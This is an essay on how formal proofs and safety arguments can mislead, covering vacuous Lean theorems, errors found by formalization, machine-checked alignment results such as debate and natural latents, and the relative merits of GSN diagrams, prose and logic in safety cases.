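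### A safety theorem about nothing

Suppose that a robot arm works inside a fenced cell. Its controller knows whether a stop signal is on and whether the job is finished, and its policy is a rule for choosing to work or stop in each case. The author calls a policy obedient if it stops whenever the signal is on, diligent if it works whenever the job is unfinished, and safe if it stops whenever a person is in the cell. The theorem is that every obedient and diligent policy is safe. In Lean it looks like this:

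```
inductive Action | work | stop
abbrev Policy := Bool → Bool → Action

def Obedient (p : Policy) : Prop :=
  ∀ finished, p true finished = Action.stop
def Diligent (p : Policy) : Prop :=
  ∀ signal, p signal false = Action.work
def Safe (p : Policy) : Prop :=
  ∀ person signal finished : Bool,
    person = true → p signal finished = Action.stop

theorem arm_is_safe (p : Policy)
    (h1 : Obedient p) (h2 : Diligent p) : Safe p := by
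  have h := (h1 false).symm.trans (h2 true)
  cases h
```

"Bool" is the type of yes-or-no values, ∀ means "for every", and the last two lines are the proof. The proof is valid and uses no axioms. The table shows what the definitions require.

| Stop signal | Job | Obedient policy | Diligent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | unfinished | must stop | must work |
| on | finished | must stop | free |
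| off | unfinished | free | must work |
| off | finished | free | free |

No policy can meet both requirements in the first row, so none of the 16 possible policies is both obedient and diligent. The theorem is therefore *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but applies to no policy. Its proof derives the contradiction that stopping and working are the same action, and anything follows from a contradiction. The same two lines would also prove that every obedient and diligent policy is unsafe.

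Each definition looks reasonable by itself, and in a real file they might be hundreds of lines apart. One convention that exposes the problem is to construct an example, here a specific policy, and prove that it is both obedient and diligent. The author would get stuck, look for the reason, and probably redefine a diligent policy as one that works when the job is unfinished *and the signal is off*. A policy that works in that case and stops in the other three is then a valid example.

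Now the old proof fails, and no other can replace it, because a diligent policy keeps working if a person walks in while the signal is off and the job is unfinished. The contradiction had hidden a missing assumption, that the signal is on whenever a person is in the cell. A switch on the door might ensure this.

If the author adds this assumption as a hypothesis about every combination of person and signal, it is false, because one combination has a person inside and the signal off. The theorem is then vacuous again. The author should instead restrict the definition of safety to situations that the switch allows. The theorem then follows immediately from obedience, and the proof doesn't use diligence. People are protected only if the door switch works, which Lean cannot check.

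A proved non-example guards against a definition that everything satisfies. For example, an author might define an obedient policy as one for which *there is* a case where, if the signal is on, the policy stops. Every policy meets this definition, because any case with the signal off satisfies the condition. The author would discover the mistake when trying to prove that a policy of always working is not obedient.

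Examples must be realistic to be very useful, so it is better to prove one close to the system that someone intends to build. An arm that never moves is obedient, so it satisfies the repaired theorem, just as thrust reversers that never work satisfy the aviation requirement discussed earlier. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents that improve themselves, makes this kind of review easier with an index from each result to the Lean declarations behind it. The index includes proofs that hypotheses can be met and marks statistical claims that the paper assumes instead of deriving.

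### Vacuous specifications in hardware

Hardware engineers met the same problem in model checking, in which a program explores every state a design can reach and tests whether a temporal formula holds. The requirement that every request eventually gets a reply holds vacuously in a design where no request can ever occur. In 2001 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its surroundings. The 20% figure summarizes one group's industrial experience and is not a controlled count, but engineers had written these specifications for real designs.

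Beer and colleagues also gave an efficient way to detect such passes. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), later researchers extended the idea to any formula with a part that doesn't affect the result, and commercial model checkers now routinely test for it. No equivalent exists for the hand-written checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. There is no general method for theorems either, because no program can always determine whether anything satisfies a given set of hypotheses, so the author has to supply an example that does.

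### How often formal statements miss the intended meaning

A formal statement can apply to something and still not be the intended one. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives a good indication of how often careful people miss this. Its creators formalised 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand and reviewed the results. They then had AI models search for mismatches and checked the findings themselves. The formal statement was wrong in 11 cases, so human review had missed errors in at least 22% of the statements. In another seven cases, the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

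None of these 50 statements came with a formal proof, so no failed proof could warn of an error. The same is true of Formal Conjectures, a public collection that includes many unsolved problems. By October 2026 it had 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 corrections of mismatches, about one for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed several. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) analyses 291 earlier corrections and attributes 48% to misrepresenting the source, for example by using the wrong quantifier or omitting a hypothesis. Another 35% involved the way Lean represents things. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so 3 − 5 = 0.

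Sometimes nobody notices the mismatch until someone has proved the wrong theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) cites Erdős Problem 124, which an AI prover solved in a weaker form than intended. Even when nobody has made a mistake, readers can easily assume that the code proves more than it does. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

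Automatic judges can miss many mismatches between a statement and its formal translation. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a judge rated about 97% of AI-written translations correct, while human evaluators accepted only 60% to 70%. Human reviewers miss some too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) used reviewers to judge translations of textbook statements, and Lean later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful ones.

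In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) describe an audit tool that checks separately whether a paper's theorems match their Lean versions and whether those versions are fully proved. For each theorem in the paper, the tool retrieves possible counterparts from the Lean files. A language model judges whether any of them matches, without seeing whether the Lean proofs are complete. A conventional program then traces every dependency to look for unfinished proofs. A mistake by the model can therefore misreport what a theorem means, but it can't make an unproved theorem count as proved.

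One mismatch in their test is the same mistake with a constant as in the Flyspeck theorem. Two people compared 98 items from three projects with the Lean files and agreed on the correct classifications. The tool classified about 92% of the items correctly with either of two language models, but its errors differed. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 17.9% of its reports that an item was fully formalised were wrong. Only seven items were fully formalised, so this amounts to one or two wrong reports per run. With GPT-6 Sol, none of these reports were wrong, but the tool recognised only about half of the fully formalised items. In signal detection terms, the tool had a much lower threshold for flagging a mismatch with GPT-6 Sol.

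### Errors that formalization exposed

The classification of finite simple groups is the largest recent test of human proofs. The original proof spans roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the problems its AI agents found in the published arguments were minor, such as typographical errors, errors in tables and missing hypotheses. Thirty-four departures from the published record were more noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages.

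The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification of finite simple groups. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Mathematicians had relied on the classification for decades, but use alone had not exposed every error in its proof.

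The count of 34 may leave out some serious errors in those articles, because a formal proof can avoid a faulty passage by proving something slightly different. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's proof with the papers it follows. The final statement was the right one, but many intermediate results were narrower than the published versions or used different definitions. None of the differences that Asher investigated was an error in the papers or in the Lean code. But proving a narrower lemma in Lean doesn't show that the broader published lemma is correct.

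Formalization can find flaws in new work that other reviews miss. Several AI models reviewed the proofs in *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, before its author asked one to formalize the paper in Lean. On the second day, the formalization revealed gaps in two cases that the earlier reviews had passed. The model repaired them and continued for another week. When the formal version was nearly complete, a comparison with the manuscript showed that parts of the main theorem still depended on hypotheses that were not in the paper, so the result was not the paper's theorem even though every step was correct.

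### Machine-checked alignment results

A few formal alignment proposals now come with machine-checked proofs. The best documented is in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which is meant to help the judge correctly answer a question too long or hard to settle alone. The paper treats the question as a computation with many steps, some of which require human judgement, such as deciding whether a scientific study contains a clear flaw.

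*Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023), written for other Lean users, includes code that shows how the debate protocol works. At each step a debater, Alice, states the probability that the next answer is yes. Her opponent, Bob, accepts or objects. If he accepts, the protocol answers yes with that probability and goes on to the next step. If he objects, the judge, Vera, examines that step and her verdict ends the debate. The theorem is that an honest debater can bring about the right result more often than not, provided that the outcome of the computation isn't too sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of the human answers.

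Irving called the stochastic doubly-efficient debate result "a fairly simple theorem", and the main purpose of formalizing it was to learn a new version of Lean. The formalization exposed no reported error in the result. Its constants differ from those in the paper, which advises readers who are unsure to "trust the formalized constants". The project's notes, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, explain the other changes. The Lean version leaves out the limits on memory and counts only questions put to human judgement as taking time. It also assumes a slightly weaker condition on sensitivity, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. With these notes, a reviewer can see in a few minutes where the paper and the Lean version differ.

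Readers still have to decide whether the model fits real debates. The proof treats human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers each question yes or no with a fixed probability. Real judges get tired, and a debater's wording can influence them. The theorem also covers only what an honest debater can achieve, not whether training produces one.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a foundation for alignment with "machine-checked guarantees". Under the theorem, anyone whose preferences between gambles obey certain rules acts as if maximising the average of some numerical score, but this holds whether the preferences are good or bad. One definition in the paper carries the comment "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes". Lean ignores comments, so this one guarantees nothing unless the definition below it means the same thing.

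*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models the penalties needed to keep human oversight of AI effective, is more explicit about its limits. It states which part the proofs cover and that some inequalities remain unformalised because they need a larger library. Lean reports that the paper's 17 formal theorems depend on no axioms, but their hypotheses are still assumptions, as in the robot example.

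The formalization that readers examined most closely concerns *natural latents*. A natural latent of two quantities is a summary that accounts for everything they have in common and that someone could work out from either one alone. Some alignment researchers hope that such summaries will explain why different minds form the same concepts. The conjecture was that if a summary involving randomness nearly meets these conditions, then so does one without randomness, with a total error at most a constant C times as large. David Lorell and John Wentworth once thought they had proved a version of this with a factor of 9, but the proof was flawed. Lorell's *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) establishes the conjecture with C = 1771, using an AI-assisted Lean proof. Lorell didn't write the proof in prose because it was too ugly to read.

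One commenter objected that the AI might have proved something other than what Lorell intended. Another, who had already formalised the same conjecture independently and without AI, connected Lorell's proof to that version and ran it through comparator. Any remaining error in the statement would have to be one that both people had made.

Contributors soon lowered the constant, and people had to reread the statements each time. When one contributor announced a bound of 698, an AI model checked the files and found that 698 applied to an intermediate quantity and that the main theorems still had 1771. Lean proofs later brought the constant below 7, and a separate computation showed that it must be more than 2.

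Another contributor extended the theorem to any number of quantities and reported being happy with the formal statements and definitions. When asked which measure of error the theorem used, the contributor noticed that it covered the wrong kind of latent. The intended kind can be worked out from any single quantity, while the weaker kind in the proof may need all the quantities except one. These conditions are identical for two quantities, so the difference could not have shown up in the original theorem. The contributor has since proved bounds for both kinds.

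## Safety arguments in prose, diagrams and symbolic logic

Engineers used to write safety arguments in ordinary prose, and many now draw them as diagrams. Some computer scientists want to use symbolic logic as well, because a program can check the reasoning only if it is written in symbols.

### One argument in three forms

Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, used a small argument about a control system to try out different ways of writing. Condensed, it runs like this in prose:

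> The control system is acceptably safe, because its developers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every hazard they identified and built the software to the integrity levels those hazards require. Formal verification shows that hazard H1 cannot occur. H2 would be catastrophic, and fault tree analysis puts its probability below one in a million a year, the limit for catastrophic hazards. H3 would be major, and fault tree analysis puts its probability below one in a thousand a year, the limit for major hazards. Process records show that the primary protection system meets integrity level 4 and the secondary one level 2, as required.

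Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An integrity level is a grade for how strict the development process was.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents the same argument as linked boxes:

```
G1  The control system is acceptably safe
    (C1: definition of "acceptably safe")
 |
 +-- G2  Every identified hazard is eliminated or mitigated
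 |       (C2: tolerable probabilities)  (C3: list of hazards)
 |    |
 |    +-- S1  Argue over each hazard in turn
 |         |
 |         +-- G4  H1 is eliminated --> Sn1: formal verification
 |         +-- G5  H2 is below 1 in 1,000,000 a year --> Sn2: fault tree
 |         |       (J1: limit for catastrophic hazards)
 |         +-- G6  H3 is below 1 in 1,000 a year --> Sn3: fault tree
 |                 (J2: limit for major hazards)
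 |
 +-- G3  The software has the right integrity levels
         (C3: list of hazards)  (C4: guidelines on levels)
      |
      +-- G7  Primary protection is at level 4 --> Sn4: process records
      +-- G8  Secondary protection is at level 2 --> Sn5: process records
```

In a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram, rectangles show goals (G), which are claims. Parallelograms show strategies (S), and circles show solutions (Sn), GSN's name for evidence. Rounded boxes show context (C), such as definitions and background documents, and ovals show justifications (J) and assumptions. One kind of arrow runs from a claim to its support, and another runs from a claim to its context. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) is the official definition.

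John Rushby, one of the two researchers who found errors in Lamport's clock-synchronisation proof, put Holloway's argument into the language of a verification program called PVS. Slightly simplified, the version from Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, is:

```
P1  hazards = {H1, H2, H3}
P2  severity(H2) = catastrophic  ∧  level(H2) = 4
P3  severity(H3) = major  ∧  level(H3) = 2
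P4  handled(H1)
R1  for every h:  (severity(h) = catastrophic ∧ level(h) = 4)
                  ∨ (severity(h) = major ∧ level(h) = 2)  ⇒  handled(h)
R2  (handled(h) for every h in hazards)  ⇒  safe
Conclusion:  safe
```

P marks a premise that rests on evidence, and R marks a rule of reasoning. P2 and R1 imply that hazard H2 is handled, P3 and R1 imply the same for H3, and P4 covers H1. P1 lists no other hazards, so the conclusion follows by R2.

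Different mistakes are easy to miss in each form. In the full prose version, Holloway promises to show that all identified hazards have been "identified or sufficiently mitigated", where the first quoted word should be "eliminated". Taken literally, the claim is true of any list of identified hazards, however dangerous. But it sounds right, and a reader who knows what Holloway means may not notice the mistake.

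A reviewer can quickly see from the diagram that every branch ends in evidence, but it is harder to see why the evidence is enough. The branches on hazards and integrity levels are both under the top goal, and the integrity branch does not show which hazard each protection system guards against. Rushby noticed this as soon as he began to formalise the argument, because he needed a rule connecting the severities of hazards with the integrity levels of protection systems. He assumed that the primary system deals with H2 and the secondary one with H3.

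A reader could find this gap without symbols. Holloway also set the argument out like a school geometry proof, with numbered statements on the left and reasons on the right. That version has separate lines for the integrity level that each system's hazards demand. It also contains a slip, because the line concluding that all hazards have been dealt with cites the lines on H2 and H3 but not the one on H1. A reviewer can find this omission just by comparing line numbers.

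In the diagram, the list of hazards is in a context box off to one side, which a reader could take for a reference to a document. In the logical version, the statement that these are *all* the hazards has to be a premise, because the conclusion does not follow without it. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, complained that GSN context boxes had no well-defined meaning and that users were still debating what they should mean.

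The logical version also loses information, because R1, as Rushby printed it, does not mention probabilities. The conclusion would still follow if the fault tree analysis had put the chance of H2 at one in ten a year. Rushby's earlier formalisation, in *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010), requires both a low enough probability and a high enough integrity level. It sets the level for H2 at 5 "in some scale", where Holloway has 4. The proof works with either number, provided that the requirement and the evidence use the same one, so a checker could not tell whether someone had copied it wrongly.

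### The case for diagrams and the case for text

Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in response to bad prose. Earlier safety cases relied almost entirely on narrative text and tended to be unclear, badly structured and hard to follow, according to the university's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) calls GSN the most used graphical notation for safety cases. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), by the main contributors to the GSN standard, reports that the key benefit for companies is that people on a project understand the safety argument better. Whether a piece of evidence is strong enough depends on which claims rest on it, and Graydon mentions the supposed advantage that a reviewer can trace the path up to those claims in a diagram.

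The evidence here consists of reports of experience and plausible expectations. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had used a structured notation such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Many said it helped them organise their material. Four had complaints, and one of these thought GSN's extra elements distracted from what matters: "Arguments are about premises and reasonings." In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), Chris Hobbs, a safety engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, objects that GSN gives all evidence the same emphasis, so an author cannot show that a claim rests mainly on one of three pieces of evidence.

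Readers also have to learn the notation. The safety case for the Tornado, a British military jet, included an annex explaining the symbols, *Annex A to Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004). Holloway argues that people who think more easily in words than in pictures are likely to find GSN confusing, and says he is one of them. He points out that lawyers and philosophers, whose work depends on argument, almost always write in prose. In 2008 he predicted that safety engineers would eventually use text as the main form and diagrams only as a supplement, but there is little sign of this so far.

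He did not test his formats, and thought a fair experiment would be very difficult. The experimenter would have to decide, for example, whether it is worse for an argument to leave readers unconvinced of something true or to convince them of something false. The earlier experiments showed that readers' preferences can't settle the matter either.

Heavner and Holloway (2017) developed two of the text formats further in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*. In their "monograph" format, the writer states the main conclusion, lists all the supporting claims from the top down, and then argues for them from the bottom up, so that readers never have to take a premise on trust. The writer states each assumption only once, because repetition might make an assessor more confident in the system than is justified. Their table format is terser and can leave steps for the reader to fill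 in. They recommend this for assessors who know the field, citing research on learning. That advice is risky for a review, because an expert may repair a bad argument without noticing.

### Two reviewers and three safety cases

Holloway also cites the study he did with Greenwell, Knight and Pease, in which the clearest safety case was in prose. The four researchers found eight safety cases that were open to the public and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each one independently, marked any reasoning that seemed faulty, and then agreed on which of their notes described real fallacies. Adding up the results of Greenwell and colleagues for all three cases gives this table:

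| Kind of fallacy | What goes wrong | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Both | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | The premises do not bear on the claim | 5 | 15 | 4 | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | The wording is ambiguous or misleading | 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Omission of key evidence | Something essential is missing | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Red herring | Irrelevant material distracts the reader | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
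| Hasty inductive generalisation | The author infers too much from too few cases | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | The premises support some other conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | The author infers a safe whole from safe parts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Each reviewer missed about four in ten of the entries on the combined list. They agreed completely only on the fallacy of composition, which both found in the European airspace case. Reviewer B flagged none of the 12 red herrings, hasty generalisations and wrong conclusions that A found, perhaps because A had more experience with logic.

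The recurring bad inference in the aircraft-separation case accounts for 15 of the 45 entries. Counting it only once leaves 31 flaws, of which both reviewers found five. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by sampling it twice and counting the animals caught both times. The same calculation here (24 found by A, times 12 found by B, divided by 5 found by both) gives an estimate of about 58 flaws, which would mean the reviewers together missed about 27. This estimate is very rough, because it assumes that every flaw was equally easy to find and depends heavily on the number found by both reviewers.

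The counts for the individual documents are weaker evidence for prose than they appear. The reviewers found only two fallacies in the 22 pages of bulleted text on the Swiss waste store, compared with 29 in nine pages of GSN on aircraft separation and 14 in two pages of GSN on European airspace. Different teams wrote these documents about different systems, and both aviation documents were preliminary. The reviewers also read only the GSN parts of the aviation documents, which were mostly prose, so some of the missing explanations may have been elsewhere in the text. Even without these problems, the higher counts could mean either that authors reason worse in GSN or that reviewers can see bad reasoning more easily in it, which would be an argument for diagrams.

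### Graydon's survey of formal arguments

Graydon asked whether anyone had shown that formalising safety arguments is worthwhile. He searched four databases for papers on formal safety and security arguments and narrowed 72 candidates to 20. The papers used "formal" in different senses. Some proposed only stricter rules for how the boxes in a diagram may connect, leaving ordinary English inside them. Eleven proposed expressing at least part of the content in symbolic, deductive logic. Six claimed or implied that machine checks would justify more confidence in an argument, but none had substantial evidence for this.

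None of these papers showed that safety arguments often contain the kind of error a machine can catch. One tried to, citing a study by Greenwell and colleagues as evidence that logical fallacies are common. Graydon replies that none of the seven kinds of fallacy Greenwell's group found is strictly formal. The reviewers in that study used descriptions from a textbook that also covers formal fallacies, so they could have reported some.

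He then explains how each kind could remain in a formalised argument. An author who uses the wrong reasons can enter a rule such as "if reviewers have read the code and it has passed its unit tests, it meets its deadlines", and a proof checker will apply it. The checker cannot determine which evidence is essential or how the parts of a real system interact. If the author generalises from a few cases, the generalisation becomes a premise.

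Ambiguous language survives too, like the two senses of "bank" in the Desert Bank derivation. A safety engineer could make the same mistake with the word "closed":

1. closed(H1), because the hazard log lists H1 as closed;
2. closed(h) ⇒ harmless(h), because a hazard that the design has closed off cannot cause an accident;
3. so harmless(H1).

The derivation is valid, but "closed" in the log may mean only that someone has finished the paperwork. If the author instead writes signed_off(H1) in line 1 and eliminated(h) ⇒ harmless(h) in line 2, the conclusion no longer follows, and a reviewer can see that a premise is missing. However, the author has to notice the two meanings before choosing two symbols.

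Formalising an argument also makes it harder for some readers to follow. Software engineers learn symbolic logic at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors often don't, and they also use safety cases to make decisions. If their difficulty following the argument causes more mistakes than the checker prevents, formalising it makes the system less safe.

Graydon's evidence that formal fallacies are rare is thin, because it comes from two people reading three documents. He acknowledges that nobody knows how well human reviewers spot formal fallacies. Whether a fallacy counts as formal or informal also depends partly on how explicit the author has been. For example, Holloway's branch on integrity levels contains no visible formal fallacy in prose, because a sympathetic reader supplies the connection to the hazards. When Rushby put the argument into symbols, the conclusion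 did not follow without an extra rule.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

Rushby had already argued for formalising safety arguments in papers that Graydon surveyed. He asks readers to imagine altering a sound safety case slightly so that it becomes unsound, and doubts that a human reviewer would reliably notice. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, he separates doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which a program can remove, from doubt about whether the premises are true and complete, which needs human experience. If A implies B, and A is true, then B is true whatever A and B mean, so he sees no reason to use scarce experts to check that step. Theorem provers had repeatedly found flaws in arguments that he considered "cast iron". But he also wrote in 2010 that the value of the approach depends on whether bad logic is a significant danger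 in real safety cases, and called for experiments. Among the twenty papers' authors, Graydon credits only Rushby with being candid about this.

Rushby cites the disagreements between Greenwell's reviewers as evidence that human review is unreliable. The disagreements do show this, but the flaws the reviewers missed were of the kind he would still leave people to find. His proposal would help if checking the logic takes time that reviewers could spend on the premises. Graydon suggested measuring this by asking one group to look only for informal fallacies and another to look for both formal and informal ones, but nobody seems to have done so. Rushby describes the arguments in safety cases as "large, but simple".

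Rushby's own treatment of Holloway's example gives some idea of how the work would divide. He imagines sceptical reviewers who worry that H2 and H3 might occur together, for instance because both protection systems fail at once. The developers add the joint event as a fourth hazard, H23, and a rule that handling H2 and H3 separately is enough to handle H23. The proof succeeds, but only by assuming what the reviewers doubt. When they switch the rule off with what Rushby calls a defeater, the proof fails. The developers then add a second argument for H23, based on experience with a similar system, and the reviewers doubt that too. Both sides eventually accept a premise that at most one of the two doubts is justified, and the proof succeeds again.

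People found the problem here and proposed all the answers. The program traced what depended on what, which could be very useful in a safety case of several thousand pages, but it could not determine whether the final premise was true. Two protection systems might well fail together for a reason that also undermines the comparison with the older system.

Rushby and Graydon also disagree about whether reviewers can judge the premises separately. Rushby thinks that once a program has checked the logic, people can concentrate on each piece of evidence in isolation. Graydon thinks that people still need to see how the argument uses that evidence. Suppose that engineers have measured how long a task takes when nothing interrupts it. The measurement may be good enough for one claim and dangerously misleading for another. Rushby answers that reviewers can remove a premise and see which conclusions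 fail. Doing so shows which conclusions depend on the measurement, but not how accurate it has to be.

Putting an argument into deductive form can also distort it. McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, give the example of a rock lying on the floor beyond a broken window. If the rock was not there before, and nothing else nearby could have broken the window, it is reasonable to conclude that a rock broke it. To make the conclusion certain, we must add the premise that whenever all this is true, a rock broke the window. That premise is too strong, because someone could have put the rock there afterwards. McCardel and colleagues think safety arguments will usually have the same problem. R2, the rule that a system is safe if its developers have handled every hazard on their list, is a premise of this kind. Rushby prefers to put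 the doubt in such a premise, where reviewers can see it. But a reviewer who knows that every case contains a few premises that are not strictly true still has to decide which ones matter.

Since these papers appeared, AI models have made formal versions much easier to write, as the recent Lean projects show. That weakens one of Graydon's objections, but reviewers still have to read and understand the premises.

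### Experiments on notation

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment to determine whether notation influences the structure of a safety argument. In his 2019 paper, Hobbs cites it as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. He argues that someone using GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. But people who write safety cases in prose usually do that too, so that goal may matter more than the diagrams. The one-line summary of the experiment gives no figures, and an effect on how people build arguments would not show how many flaws reviewers find. Hobbs's company has since kept GSN but changed the question that its engineers answer while using it.

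No one appears to have run a controlled comparison of prose, GSN and symbolic logic for finding flaws in the same safety argument. The closest studies are in computer security, where analysts record threats, weaknesses and consequences in tables or diagrams. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* reports that people who used tables did better on simple comprehension tasks and on some complex ones. The researchers measured recall, the share of the correct items that a participant listed, and precision, the share of listed items that were correct. A reviewer asked whether the tasks favoured tables, so Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi ran a further experiment with 61 professionals, using diagrams with text labels and a plainer style.

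Recall resembles a hit rate, but in these experiments it measured how well participants extracted information that the document contained. A reviewer of a safety argument also has to notice what it leaves out and check whether one claim supports another. Tables are good for looking things up, but diagrams may be better for following connections, as in the earlier experiment in which students worked faster when a B specification came with diagrams. The security results give some reason to doubt that diagrams are always easier to understand, but they don't show that reviewers would find more flaws in a table.

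A direct comparison of the formats would need the same seeded flaws in each, but some flaws can occur in only one. A line in Holloway's proof table can cite H2 and H3 but omit H1, an error that can't occur in prose because it has no line numbers. Confusing "identified" with "eliminated" is easy in a sentence but unlikely in a formula that uses the symbol "handled" throughout. An experimenter who used only flaws that fit all three formats would leave out the mistakes that a change of format prevents or introduces.

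## Formats and questions that make reviewers look for faults

A safety argument usually contains only reasons to believe that the system is safe, whether it is written in prose, boxes or formulas. In the first capture-the-flag experiment, people seem to have looked for a winning plan and stopped once they found one. Reviewers of a safety case start with something similar, a complete argument from the evidence to the conclusion that the system is safe. To reject it, they have to imagine, with no help from the text, how the system could be dangerous even if all the evidence is genuine.

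### The confirmation bias criticism

In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, was lost over Afghanistan. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recounts the official review, in which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft. He found that the aircraft's actual safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially paperwork. He wanted safety cases to be about managing risk, not assuming safety.

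Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, generalised this criticism. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Hawkins summarises her objections to such arguments. People who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, so they tend to ignore contrary evidence. They often write the case after the design is finished, when it can no longer influence the design and everyone wants it to succeed. They may also come to treat the document as the goal. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes companies with a "paperwork culture", whose employees write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the system safe.

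Leveson (2014) prefers regulators to prescribe what developers must do. In a mailing-list message, *NYTimes*, she argued that developers who have to follow a specific process can't choose which information the regulator sees. She was answering Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway. He thought that developers could select their facts under any kind of regulation, and that you often can't tell from a beautiful record of a review how good the review was. A fixed list of analyses prevents a developer from leaving out an awkward one, but not from interpreting its results generously.

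Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the British safety case rules for offshore oil, accepts the point about confirmation bias. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he replies that this is why British and Australian regulators challenge each safety case rigorously. He also disputes Leveson's unsourced statement that offshore oil has had much higher accident rates with safety cases. Rigorous challenge needs capable regulators, though, and Leveson doubted that the United States could find or pay for enough people able to evaluate any argument a company might write.

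In this debate, confirmation bias is mainly a fault of authors, as it was in Hobbs's experiment on notation, but reviewers have their own reasons to agree with an argument. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (Leveson, 2014), part of a later exchange, replies to Peter Ladkin, who objected to the term "confirmation bias" but described how long arguments win acceptance. Ladkin wrote that when a case runs to hundreds of pages and the reader can't follow half of the mathematics, believing it is close to an act of faith. He said people accept it because honest, dedicated colleagues put a huge amount of work into it. He added that critics can almost always find holes in such an argument, yet some of the systems turn out to be safe. A reviewer told only to find faults will therefore find some, and someone still has to decide which matter.

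Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), of the University of York, where much of the work on safety cases began, answer Leveson and other critics in *Safety Cases*. They call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. They reject other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers produce a safety case only at the end of development. They concede that the evidence for safety cases is poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. But hardly any safety activity has better evidence, so they think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and under what conditions.

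This reply answers the objection about timing better than the one about bias. A team can start its safety case on the first day and still look only for evidence that supports it. The team may even become more attached to an argument it has been developing for years.

### Writing the doubts into the argument

One remedy is to make authors state how their argument could fail. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might be wrong. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018), an earlier version of the official definition of GSN, gives the example of an argument that a driver must be breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 mph. The car being on a private road would be an *undercutting* defeater, because the premise would still be true but the conclusion would no longer follow. A faulty speedometer would be an *undermining*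 defeater, a reason to doubt the evidence. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim itself, such as a report of an incident involving a failure that the safety case claims has never occurred.

Some engineers structure the whole safety argument around doubts about its claims. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose this in *Eliminative Induction* as a way to determine how much confidence a safety case deserves. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines an *eliminative argument* as one in which confidence is the absence of doubt. The engineer identifies every source of doubt and shows why certain doubts no longer apply, so evidence supports a claim only by removing a reason to disbelieve it.

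A formal proof can be part of such an argument. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) sets out a scheme for doing this, which includes doubts about claims, evidence and inferences. Under this scheme, the author in the earlier robot arm example would have to write "unless no policy is both obedient and diligent" and "unless the door switch fails". Lean accepted the first version of that theorem with neither doubt answered.

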